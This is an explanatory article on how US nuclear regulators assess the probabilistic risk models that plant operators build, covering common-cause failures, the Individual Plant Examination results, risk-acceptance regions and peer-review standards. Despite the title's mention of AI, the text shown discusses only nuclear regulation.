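# How nuclear regulators judge the risk models that plant operators build, and what carries over to AI

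## What a plant risk model is and what it is used for

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident and what chain of failures would cause it. Nuclear engineers gave the method its present form in the 1970s. Outside the United States, it is called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). In the US, the company that holds a plant's operating licence (the licensee) builds a PRA of that plant. When the licensee wants to change the terms of its licence, it can submit the results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. NRC staff must then decide how far to trust the results.

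An analyst who builds a PRA asks which accidents could happen, how probable each one is, and how much harm it would do. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the NRC's research office, defines risk as the three answers together. Engineers often use a shorter definition, probability times consequence, added up over all accidents. This is useful for comparing a plant with a numerical goal, but it leaves out the descriptions of the accidents and can give a frequent small mishap the same score as a rare disaster.

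### How analysts build the model

The analyst starts by listing initiating events, which are disturbances that knock a plant out of normal operation, such as a broken pipe, a loss of power from the grid, a fire, or an earthquake. The analyst then draws an event tree for each one. Each fork in the tree represents whether a safety system works or whether the operators take a necessary action. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

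To get the probabilities at the forks, the analyst draws fault trees, as NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system, such as "no water from the standby pumps", and works down to individual causes like a stuck valve, an open circuit breaker or a switch that a technician left in the wrong position after a test. Logic gates connect the levels. With an AND gate, all the failures below it must happen together to cause the failure above, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough.

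Software then reduces the trees to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of an initiating event and failures that together cause core damage, but would not if any one of them were absent. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the failures. As long as these numbers are small, adding up the cut set frequencies gives a good approximation of the total core damage frequency.

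The failure probabilities for pumps, valves and diesel generators come mostly from operating records. Analysts usually take an industry-wide failure rate and revise it with the plant's own history, using Bayes' theorem. Human error probabilities, the estimated chances that the crew fails to carry out a needed action, are harder to estimate. They rest heavily on judgement about how much time the crew would have, how good the procedure is and what the control room would show them. In its policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC conceded that the methods were "not fully developed" for errors of commission (a crew actively doing the wrong thing) or for the influence of management and organisation.

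PRAs come in three levels. A Level 1 PRA models accident sequences up to core damage. Level 2 continues the core-damage sequences through the containment, the structure around the reactor, to estimate how much radioactive material escapes and how often. Level 3 models how the release spreads downwind to estimate injuries, cancers and contaminated land.

Regulators rely mostly on two numbers from this work. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. "Core damage" means that the core loses its water cover and heats up until severe fuel damage is expected in enough of the core to harm people off site if the radioactive material escaped. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated yearly frequency of a rapid, unmitigated release that comes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The NRC treats CDF as a stand-in for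 neighbours' long-term cancer risk and LERF as a stand-in for their risk of prompt death, because both frequencies are much easier to calculate than deaths.

A core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 per year is a rate, used to calculate the chance of an accident over a given period. It does not mean that an accident will happen every ten thousand years. Siu and colleagues collected licensees' estimates for 61 US reactors, which ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year and averaged about 5 in 100,000. For the whole US fleet, that average implies roughly a 1 in 200 chance of a core-damage accident each year.

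### A two-pump example

Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater, the flow that carries heat away from the reactor, 0.1 times a year. Two standby pumps start automatically, and either one is enough. Each fails with probability 0.01. If both fail, the operators can start a backup cooling system by hand, but they fail to do so with probability 0.01.

The obvious calculation multiplies the numbers together. Both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the frequency of core damage by this route is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year.

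This assumes that the pumps fail independently, and real pumps often don't. The same crew may have fitted both with the same wrong gasket, or both may draw water from the same clogged intake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures are common-cause failures that disable both pumps. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The remaining 0.0095 of each pump's failure probability is independent. The sequence now has two minimal cut sets.

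| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater lost; both pumps fail from one shared cause; operators fail | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.01 | 5.0 in 10 million |
| Feedwater lost; each pump fails independently; operators fail | 0.1 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.01 | 0.9 in 10 million |
| Total | | 5.9 in 10 million |

So the answer is about 6 in 10 million, nearly six times the first one. Shared causes account for about 85% of the total, even though only one pump failure in twenty has a shared cause.

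Omitting common-cause failure distorts decisions as well as totals. Suppose the licensee offers to install a third identical pump. In the model without common-cause failure, the frequency falls a hundredfold, but if the shared cause would disable all three pumps, the true improvement is about 15%. The operators' 0.01 matters just as much because it multiplies everything. Raising it to 0.1, which is easy to argue for if the crew is busy dealing with two failed pumps, makes the total ten times higher. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal any of these problems, because it is correct in every version.

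### Where the method came from

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, licensed reactors using what engineers call a deterministic approach rather than probabilities. Regulators picked a set of severe but plausible accidents, and the designer had to show, with generous margins, that the plant could withstand each of them. This approach was based on "defence in depth", the principle of using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one.

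The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) recounts how small-scale tests of emergency cooling systems in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that much of the emergency water might run out of a broken pipe. The agency tried and failed to keep the results quiet. During the controversy that followed, Senator John Pastore asked for a quantified, probabilistic assessment of reactor safety. The agency's first response did not include one, so in the summer of 1972 it started another project under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1975 his team published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants.

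Some of its results contradicted what most engineers then believed. Regulation had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks could contribute more to risk, and that human error, common-cause failures and equipment not officially classified as safety equipment deserved close attention.

Reviewers criticized the study's numbers more than its insights. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, a review group set up by the NRC, praised the study for making the discussion of reactor safety more rational, but judged that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The committee blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, which changed the result in the two-pump example by a factor of six. It also found that the executive summary misrepresented the report. The Commission accepted the criticism, declined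 to endorse the summary and told its staff not to use the results uncritically.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had listed this kind of sequence among the main contributors to core damage. The accident was good evidence for the study's account of how serious accidents happen, but much weaker evidence about how often they happen, since one event is compatible with a very wide range of frequencies. Both major inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of PRA.

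Officials remained cautious about the numbers despite the new enthusiasm for the method. A 1984 NRC reference document, quoted by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, put the uncertainty in core-melt frequency at about a factor of ten for failures inside the plant, before counting doubts about modelling assumptions. For earthquakes, fires and floods, it put the uncertainty at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction. It added that nobody could validate the results directly, for lack of data. GAO (1986), the audit office of the US Congress, warned the NRC against making PRA estimates the "sole or primary basis" for its decisions.

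In its 1995 policy statement, the Commission said it wanted more use of PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as the state of the art allowed, to complement the deterministic rules and support defence in depth. It wanted estimates to be realistic and the supporting data to be open to public review. It expected PRA to help remove needless conservatism from the rules and to justify new rules where appropriate. "Risk-informed" became the standard word for decisions that use a PRA result as one input among several.

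### Why operating plants built PRAs, and what they do with them

US plants already had licences by then, granted under deterministic rules. The Commission wrote in 1995 that its policy was not meant to "prescribe or require" any use of PRA, and that any requirement on licensees would have to come through formal rulemaking. In 1988 it had asked every operator to look for weak points in its plants, but it accepted other methods besides PRA. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) still described only limited use of PRA for natural hazards at the 104 operating reactors, and the NRC agreed in its reply (2012) to analyse whether it should make such PRAs compulsory.

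Licensees took up PRA mostly in the hope of relief from regulatory requirements. A licensee with a PRA can argue for keeping a diesel generator out of service longer during repairs, for testing some equipment less often, or for a fire protection programme built around the fires that matter most at its plant. It can also ask to apply lighter quality-assurance rules to components that contribute little to risk. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the agency's main guide to judging PRAs was used chiefly for voluntary requests like these for two decades. Some of the voluntary programmes require every participant to have a PRA.

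New reactors face different requirements. Applicants for a standard design certification must describe a PRA and its results, and applicants under Part 53, an optional licensing route that the NRC has now finalised, must perform a PRA or another systematic risk evaluation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The NRC also uses PRAs to plan inspections, rank inspection findings by seriousness, and decide how large a team to send after an incident. PRA findings about total power loss led it to impose a new rule in 1988. Other PRA findings showed that equipment for controlling combustible gas in certain containments would do little good in the accidents that posed significant risk, so the NRC dropped requirements for it.

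### A number that accidents cannot check

The licensee therefore builds the model and also benefits when the model gives a low CDF. It does have reasons to want an accurate model, since it uses the same PRA to plan maintenance and would lose a very expensive plant in a meltdown. But a low CDF brings the same licensing benefit whether the plant is safe or the analyst left out the shared gasket. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, complained in August 2000 that owners were doing the calculations, that the NRC had set no minimum standards for them, and that the results were "overly optimistic".

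Accidents are too rare to expose a bad model. A plant with a claimed CDF of 5 in 100,000 per year that runs for 60 years has about a 0.3% chance of core damage over its whole life if the claim is right, and about a 3% chance if the true figure is ten times higher. Either way, the plant will very probably retire without core damage.

Pooling data from the whole fleet still leaves the average CDF uncertain. Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of US operation. They derive a 90% range for the average CDF of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so the top of the range is eighty times the bottom. The average that licensees now report falls within this range. At that average, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been a bit under one in five, so the accident record is consistent with the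 models but does little to confirm them.

After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, several analysts divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the world's total reactor-years. They got rates between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year, well above most PRA results. Siu and colleagues object that this calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable, despite differences in design, site and decade. The highest estimate also counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events, though one tsunami struck all three units. These are fair objections to using a world average for a particular plant. But the less an accident elsewhere counts as evidence about that plant, the less the accident record can be used to challenge its PRA. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between PRA results and estimates from the accident record should prompt PRA analysts to re-examine their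 standard practices.

The inputs to a PRA are easier to test than its estimate of total risk. Pumps fail often enough to count the failures, and NRC studies of component records broadly agreed with the values in earlier PRAs. Some early estimates of initiating-event frequencies, which came from expert judgement, turned out to be too high. Operating experience is much less useful for checking whether the list of sequences is complete, whether the model includes the shared causes of failure, whether the human error probabilities are sensible, and whether the drawings match the plant. Published uncertainty ranges are little help either, because they typically cover doubt about the input values but not about the model's structure. Most of the licensee submissions that Siu and colleagues examined gave no range for CDF.

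For these things, the NRC relies on people examining the model, and in 1995 it had no agreed standard for them to use. One commenter on the draft policy statement urged the NRC to require rigorous standards, while another feared that detailed standards would remove useful flexibility. The Commission answered that it would require quality "commensurate with the proposed application". It had already concluded that the plant-by-plant studies it was then receiving varied too much to provide a complete basis for such decisions.

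## Why similar plants reported very different risks

The plant-by-plant studies began with Generic Letter 88-20, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Commission had concluded in 1985 that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public. But experience with early PRAs suggested that individual plants had their own weak points, which their owners could often fix cheaply. The NRC therefore asked every licensee to look for them.

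Each licensee had three years to carry out an Individual Plant Examination (IPE) and report the results under oath. The NRC estimated that each response would take 8,100 person-hours, or about four person-years. It wanted the licensee's own engineers to do as much of the work as possible, so that the plant's procedures and training would reflect what they learned. The IPE covered equipment failures, human errors and floods from burst pipes inside the plant while the reactor was running at full power. PRA was optional, but Callan (1997), in *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*, a report to the commissioners, noted that every licensee had done a fairly detailed one.

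### What the NRC reviewed

Each licensee sent the NRC its results and kept the detailed documentation in its own files. Contractors did the basic review of each submission, and a board of PRA experts from NRC staff and consultants audited the contractors' work. The reviewers concentrated on whether the licensee's method could find vulnerabilities, according to *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* (Taylor, 1996). They also asked whether the information was complete and whether the results were reasonable for a plant with that design and operating history.

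By March 1996 the staff had finished 45 of the 75 reviews and had declined to accept three submissions, for the Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion plants. By October 1997 it had finished all 75 and had accepted all but the Crystal River and Susquehanna submissions.

Acceptance meant that the licensee had made the kind of search the NRC wanted. The NRC was not certifying that the core damage frequency was right, or that the model was good enough for any other purpose. It was also not confirming that the licensee had made the improvements it promised, a check that Callan still listed among the staff's planned follow-up work in late 1997.

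### The spread of results

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected the results in a report, *Individual Plant Examination Program*, usually cited as NUREG-1560, which it issued in draft in late 1996. The 75 submissions covered 108 reactor units of two basic types. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water liquid, and this water heats a second water circuit that makes the steam.

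In *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC, Camp, Dingman and colleagues report that boiling water reactors (BWRs) had lower core damage frequencies on average than pressurized water reactors. BWRs have more systems for injecting water into the reactor, and their operators can lower the reactor's pressure more easily, which lets them also use low-pressure pumps. Pipe breaks and other leaks therefore contributed less to their risk.

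But the two types overlapped considerably. All but a few BWRs had CDFs within a tenfold range. Among the PWRs, Westinghouse plants with three cooling loops generally had the highest CDFs, and Babcock & Wilcox plants generally had the lowest. The gap between the averages of these two groups was only about as large as the spread within either one, so a plant's design family was a poor guide to the CDF its owner would report.

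Three kinds of accident dominated the results for each type. Two of them were common to both:

| Accident | What happens | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Station blackout | The plant loses grid power and its emergency generators | Both types |
| Transient | A disturbance shuts the reactor down, and systems that should cool it then fail | Both types; for BWRs, mainly loss of water injection or loss of heat removal |
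| Loss-of-coolant accident | Water escapes through a break or leak | PWRs |

Within these broad classes, the leading accident varied a great deal from plant to plant. Camp and colleagues attributed much of the variation to support systems, such as the cooling water, electrical power, ventilation and compressed air that the main safety systems need to run. One failed support system can disable several safety systems at once. Plants that look alike on a diagram of the reactor often have support systems that are connected quite differently.

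### Tracing the gap in one group of reactors

In the BWR 3/4 group, real differences between plants were mixed up with differences between analysts. The group's 15 submissions covered 21 units, all with the same basic arrangement of two high-pressure injection pumps driven by steam turbines. Yet their reported CDFs varied more than those of any other BWR group. Several plants reported CDFs below those of all the other BWRs, and one plant with two units was far below the rest.

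In a station blackout, the steam-driven pumps can keep the core covered for a while without mains power, but their controls run on batteries. Once the batteries are flat, cooling stops unless somebody has restored power. Taylor reported battery lives ranging from two hours at Brunswick to fourteen at Pilgrim, where operators would switch off less important equipment to save charge. Plants with more than four hours of battery life had significantly lower core damage frequencies from blackouts.

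The emergency generators differed too. Plants had two to four diesel generators per unit. Fermi 2 also had a gas turbine, and Pilgrim and Vermont Yankee had a separate power line from outside the plant. Hope Creek's cooling water arrangement made its diesels less reliable. Because these differences are in the plants themselves, accurate models should produce different risk estimates for them.

Susquehanna's blackout risk was low for a different kind of reason: its analysts had removed common-cause failures of the diesel generators from the model, which made the emergency power supply look more reliable. The effect of removing them grows with the number of generators. Suppose a plant has four diesels, any one of which is enough, and each fails with probability 0.02. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.02⁴, or about 1.6 in 10 million. If 1% of each diesel's failures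 come from a cause that disables all four, the chance is about 2 in 10,000, more than a thousand times higher. Camp and colleagues did not name the two-unit plant at the bottom of the group, but Susquehanna is one of the group's six two-unit plants.

Modelling choices mattered more in accidents where the plant can no longer remove heat from the containment. The pumps keep supplying the reactor with water, but steam heats a large pool inside the containment, and the pressure rises. Eventually the operators vent the containment or it fails. Either event can fill the reactor building with steam or leave the pumps drawing water that is close to boiling.

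Some analysts assumed that the pumps would always fail under these conditions, and others assumed that they would keep working. Taylor traced part of the disagreement to real differences in pumps and venting procedures, and part to the use of engineering judgement instead of a plant-specific analysis. The dispute is about success criteria, the minimum set of working equipment that an analyst counts as enough to prevent core damage. The choice of criteria can change the CDF a lot. If a plant would get into this situation 20 times in a million years, an analyst who assumes the pumps always fail adds 20 per million years to the CDF, while one who gives them a 5% chance of failing adds 1 per million years.

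A few licensees reran their models with one feature changed, and Taylor collected the results:

| Plant | Change in the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monticello | Batteries last six hours instead of four | Blackout CDF falls by 28% |
| Cooper | Batteries last eight hours instead of four | Blackout CDF falls by 38% |
| Monticello | A small diesel generator recharges the batteries | Blackout CDF falls by 68% |
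| Fermi 2 | No gas turbine generator | Blackout CDF rises more than tenfold |
| Fermi 2 | No containment venting | Total CDF rises about tenfold |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone comparing plants. Most BWRs with this kind of containment had by then installed a hardened vent, a strong pipe that carries steam outside without filling the reactor building, but some licensees left the vent out of their models. At a plant like Fermi 2, leaving out an existing vent would raise the reported CDF about as much as not having one, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether the plant lacked a vent or the model omitted it.

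Taylor judged that plant features generally influenced the blackout results more than modelling did. For loss of heat removal, he described the modelling assumptions as an important area of uncertainty. So real differences between plants explained part of the spread in reported risks, and how large a part depended on the type of accident.

### Pump seals and operators

In PWRs, one of the biggest influences was the seals on the reactor coolant pumps. These pumps push water through the reactor at high pressure, and the seals around their shafts need constant cooling. If a loss of power or cooling water stops that cooling, the seals may leak, causing a loss-of-coolant accident. Operators then have to replace the lost water as well as remove heat.

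Most Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had a type of seal that the industry believed was less prone to damage. Camp and colleagues explain that analysts therefore gave seal leaks less weight there than at Westinghouse plants. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, and the rest comes from the leakage model the analyst chose. That choice also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Longer-lasting batteries or better feedwater pumps can prevent core damage if the seals hold. If the seals leak badly, the core may be damaged no matter how well those systems work, so the same improvements look much less useful in a model that assumes large leaks.

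Some licensees with older BWRs largely ignored leaks from the equivalent seals on their pumps. Those plants had isolation condensers, which cool the reactor during a blackout without a pump, but a seal leak would stop them from working. The plants' blackout CDFs were lower than those of newer BWRs, partly because the condensers seemed to be more reliable than the system that replaced them. Ignoring the leaks also made the difference look larger than it was.

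Human error probabilities also reflected both plant design and analysts' judgment. After a pipe break in a PWR, the emergency pumps eventually empty their storage tank and must draw water from the containment floor instead. The switch is automatic at Combustion Engineering plants, but operators make it by hand at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Among plants that relied on manual action, the CDF also depended on how well each analyst thought the operators would do. For accidents in which a BWR fails to shut down its chain reaction, Camp and colleagues found that the modelling of human errors caused most of the variation.

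### What the licensees found

The programme worked fairly well as a search for weak points. Taylor reported that nearly all the licensees in the BWR 3/4 group had planned or made changes to deal with station blackout. Some installed more diesel generators or set up dedicated lines to other power sources. Others wrote procedures for connecting one electrical supply to another, or for using the diesel-driven fire pump to put water into the reactor. Some planned to switch the fans that cool a pump room from mains to battery power, because a steam-driven pump can fail if its room overheats.

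Some discoveries concerned the emergency procedures. At Nine Mile Point Unit 1, analysts found that a containment at 400°F (about 200°C) could fail before reaching the pressure at which operators were supposed to vent it. Several licensees also questioned the industry's guidelines for flooding the containment after a core melts. The rising water would compress the gas above it, and operators would have to relieve the pressure by releasing radioactive gas without first passing it through the pool, which traps much of the contamination. Some of these licensees suspected that doing nothing might be better than flooding.

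It is hard to say how much safer all this made the plants, because the reported CDFs left out most of the blackout improvements and very few licensees calculated how much those improvements reduced risk.

The NRC requested a separate examination of fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods in 1991, and published its final account in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), or NUREG-1742. These results were even harder to compare. In the first 24 submissions, according to Callan, 13 licensees used PRA alone for earthquakes, while most of the others tested whether the plant had enough margin to survive a chosen earthquake, a method that need not produce a frequency. Screening, which drops scenarios that look too unlikely to matter, was also weak. Many licensees screened out upstream dam failures using general failure rates,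 without considering the dam's type or age. The examinations still found many practical problems, and licensees anchored loose equipment, bolted cabinets together and replaced vulnerable relays. Callan also noted that fires or earthquakes could sometimes contribute nearly as much to CDF as internal events, so an IPE might cover only about half of a plant's total.

### Why the results could not settle licensing questions

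An engineer who learns that a plant's batteries would run out in two hours can act on that whether the plant's CDF is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. Errors in the CDF matter more for a licensing decision, which may depend on the number itself or on a small change in it.

Bad modelling could also make analysts miss weaknesses. An analyst who leaves out common-cause failures will not discover that all the diesel generators depend on the same cooling water valve. But missing a weakness at one plant did not make the discoveries at other plants less useful, whereas every error in a CDF directly affects a decision based on it.

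In NUREG-1150, its study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution with any estimated core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, because of remaining uncertainties such as events that analysts had not considered. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the industry's risk assessments covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel in storage pools, which could also cause serious harm.

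By 1997 many IPEs were also out of date, and Callan reported that inspectors would need to consult the licensees' current PRAs as well. That July, NRC staff and contractors spent five days on a much closer review of the PRA for Comanche Peak in Texas, whose owner wanted to use it to justify changes in equipment testing. They examined the models, data and backup calculations, and found missing success paths, thin documentation of human error probabilities and optimistic assumptions about repairing broken equipment. The reviewers considered these weaknesses minor and fixable. Still, the NRC had accepted Comanche Peak's IPE by October, which suggests that the earlier reviews could leave a lot unexamined.

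In *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol.1, Draft* (1997), the engineers Kukielka and Jebsen attributed part of the spread to the "disparate views and multiple approaches" of people working in a young discipline. That is a fair defence of the analysts, but it gave the NRC no way to tell whether a low risk estimate reflected a safe plant or optimistic modelling. The draft of NUREG-1560 listed what a good PRA should contain, and in June 1997 NRC staff began talks with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers about a formal standard. Entergy Operations, a plant operator, warned in *Comments Regarding Draft NUREG-1560* (1997) that pursuing some of the listed qualities could require a "vast expansion of resources".

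## Deciding how good the model must be for the decision

A PRA can be good enough for one decision and not for another. A model that leaves out fires may be fine for a request to test a valve less often, if the plant doesn't need that valve to survive a fire. The same model would be no use for a request to remove fire barriers. So before anyone judges the model, the licensee has to say exactly what it wants to change.

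The main guide for such requests is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The licensee first lists the rules, equipment and procedures that the change would affect, and considers the original reason for each requirement. It then traces how the change would alter the accident sequences.

Suppose a licensee wants to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of 3. The change affects accident sequences in which the plant loses grid power. The PRA needs a careful model of grid failures, the other generators, the batteries and the causes of failure they share. Its model of accidents in which grid power stays on can be cruder.

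The licensee can then work out what the PRA needs:

- **Scope:** which hazard groups (classes of accident causes, such as fires or earthquakes) and which operating states (full power, low power or shutdown) the model must cover.
- **Level of detail:** whether the model has parts that correspond to the change. If it treats the whole emergency power supply as one block, the analyst has nowhere to enter a longer generator outage.
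- **Technical elements:** whether the analysts carried out each standard step properly, such as setting success criteria or estimating human error.
- **Plant representation:** whether the model matches the plant as it is now built and run.

The more the licensee's argument depends on the PRA, the better the PRA has to be. The NRC accepts a rougher model if the proposed change lowers risk, or if the argument depends mostly on conventional engineering. The licensee has to show that its methods and data suit the decision.

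NRC staff therefore distinguish the base PRA, the licensee's standing model of the plant, from the risk-informed application, the particular request that relies on it. A sound base PRA can still give a bad answer if analysts adapt it badly to the request.

### The limits on added risk

The NRC sorts requests into three regions by how much they would increase CDF and LERF. All the figures are per reactor per year.

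| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request without requiring the plant's total CDF or LERF |
| II | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers the request only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF is below 1 in 100,000 |
| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Would not normally consider the request |

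A request must meet both the CDF and LERF limits. The LERF limits are ten times lower, so they are stricter whenever more than a tenth of the added core-damage accidents would cause a large early release.

At a plant with the average reported CDF of 5 in 100,000, the largest Region II increase would raise the CDF by 20%. Five such changes would double it, so the NRC also wants licensees to track the cumulative effect of their changes. The agency acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases and still protect the public adequately. It chose stricter limits because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

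The NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries, drawing them as shaded areas on a chart. Staff look harder at a request as its numbers approach a boundary, and a licensee can argue that a result slightly over the line reflects pessimistic modelling. The exception is a programme that lets licensees approve their own changes. Under that programme, a licensee whose result is over the limit can't proceed without asking the NRC.

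### The conditions besides the numbers

Meeting the limits satisfies only one of the NRC's five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the licensee requests an exemption. It must be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, and the licensee should monitor its effects.

These conditions partly protect against a bad PRA. Suppose a licensee wants operators to open a valve by hand instead of having it open automatically. If the analysts assume that operators almost never fail, the calculated increase in CDF will be tiny. But the licensee still has to explain why it isn't relying too much on people and procedures to make up for weaker hardware.

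The NRC also wants a separate, qualitative check of whether the change weakens defences against common-cause failure, even though PRAs model some of these failures. That check would matter at a plant like Susquehanna, whose analysts had taken shared diesel failures out of the model. The agency reasons that layers of protection can also stop accidents that nobody foresaw and that are therefore missing from the PRA.

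### How a missing fire model can change the answer

Suppose a licensee's PRA covers only internal events, such as equipment failures and pipe breaks. The licensee calculates that a proposed change would add 8 in 10 million per year to the CDF. This puts the request in Region III, so the licensee doesn't have to calculate the plant's total CDF.

But the change also affects equipment that the plant would need after a fire. A rough estimate puts the added risk from fires at 3 in a million per year.

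| Source of the increase | Added CDF per year | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events alone | 0.8 in a million | III |
| Fires | 3.0 in a million | |
| Both together | 3.8 in a million | II |

The licensee must now show that the plant's total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, counting every hazard and operating state. Under a 2004 Commission policy, if a hazard group would affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the licensee must use a PRA that meets that standard. The NRC endorsed a standard for fire in 2009, so this licensee must replace its rough fire estimate with a fire PRA that meets the standard.

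A better analysis might show that the rough estimate was too pessimistic, but the fire contribution would have to be below 2 in 10 million, a fifteenth of that estimate, to get the request back into Region III. The licensee could also redesign the change so that it doesn't affect the equipment needed after a fire, or add compensating measures and include them in the model.

Now suppose the fire PRA confirms the increase and also shows that fires contribute 7 in 100,000 to the plant's total CDF, on top of 4 in 100,000 from internal events. The total is at least 1.1 in 10,000, which is over the limit for Region II. The NRC would not normally consider the request, even though the change would raise the plant's CDF by only about 3%. Because the total is only slightly over the limit, the licensee might still argue that the fire model overstates the risk. If the total were 3 in 10,000, the licensee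 would probably have to make the plant safer first.

A licensee can combine a change that raises risk with others that lower it. But the NRC doesn't want licensees to offset an increase in risk from fairly common events with a decrease in risk from rare ones such as earthquakes, even if the estimated total stays the same. Estimates for rare events are usually less certain, so the decrease may not make up for the increase.

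A high total matters even in Region III. If there are signs that a plant's CDF is well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC wants the licensee to look for ways to reduce it, and may ask why the licensee should not do so before the NRC considers even a tiny increase. This partly addresses the incentive to leave fires out of the model, since a licensee that never models them may never find out that its total is too high. The signs can come from the plant's operating history or from older studies such as the Individual Plant Examinations. But those studies left a lot out, so they may not show the problem.

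The internal-events figure is uncertain too. If every affected sequence depends on an operator action, a tenfold change in the human error probability, as in the two-pump example, would put the request in Region II even without fires. The NRC expects licensees to look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, and either test them or explain why they don't apply. An alternative is reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as good as the original assumption's. This limits how many alternatives licensees must consider, but it won't reveal a mistake that most experts share.

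### How a licensee shows that its base PRA is sound

The limits are only useful if the estimates are believable. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the agency describes one way for a licensee to show that its base PRA is good enough. It has three parts:

1. NRC staff set out what an acceptable PRA contains.
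2. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write a detailed standard, which the NRC endorses with exceptions and clarifications.
3. A team of qualified peer reviewers compares the base PRA with the standard, using a procedure that the NRC has also endorsed.

The NRC aims to "obviate the need for an in-depth review of the base PRA" by its own staff, so that they can concentrate on the key assumptions and on any problems the peer reviewers found that are relevant to the request. The agency then doesn't have to repeat the same review for every licensee request, but its staff may never look closely at a part of the model that the peer reviewers wrongly passed.

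Licensees don't have to follow this route, but the NRC warns that other routes may lead to a broader review or a lower priority for the request. Staff can still examine the base PRA in depth, for example if a request is unusual or the analysts used a novel method.

The agency has revised the guide three times since issuing a trial version:

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Trial version | February 2004 | Used ASME's 2002 standard, which covered internal events at full power but not fires |
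| Revision 1 | January 2007 | Ended the trial and used ASME's updated 2005 standard |
| Revision 2 | March 2009 | Endorsed a joint ASME/ANS standard that also covered fires, earthquakes and other hazards at full power |
| Revision 3 | December 2020 | Kept the 2009 standard, and added requirements for new methods, a newer peer review procedure and an alternative set of earthquake requirements |

The trial came about because public comments on the first draft were favourable but left technical problems open. The NRC said in *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004) that the best way to resolve them was to test the guide on real requests.

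Revision 3 dealt with a weakness in how peer review handled newly developed methods. In *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee*, a presentation by NRC staff to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020) explained that the 2009 standard neither defined these methods nor set requirements for them, so peer reviewers had no agreed test for whether a new method was good. This slowed the NRC's reviews of fire protection requests, and staff lost confidence that peer review could assess new methods. Revision 3 addressed this with 21 detailed requirements from an industry group. The staff also put more emphasis on fixing any defects that peer reviewers find in a new method before a licensee uses it.

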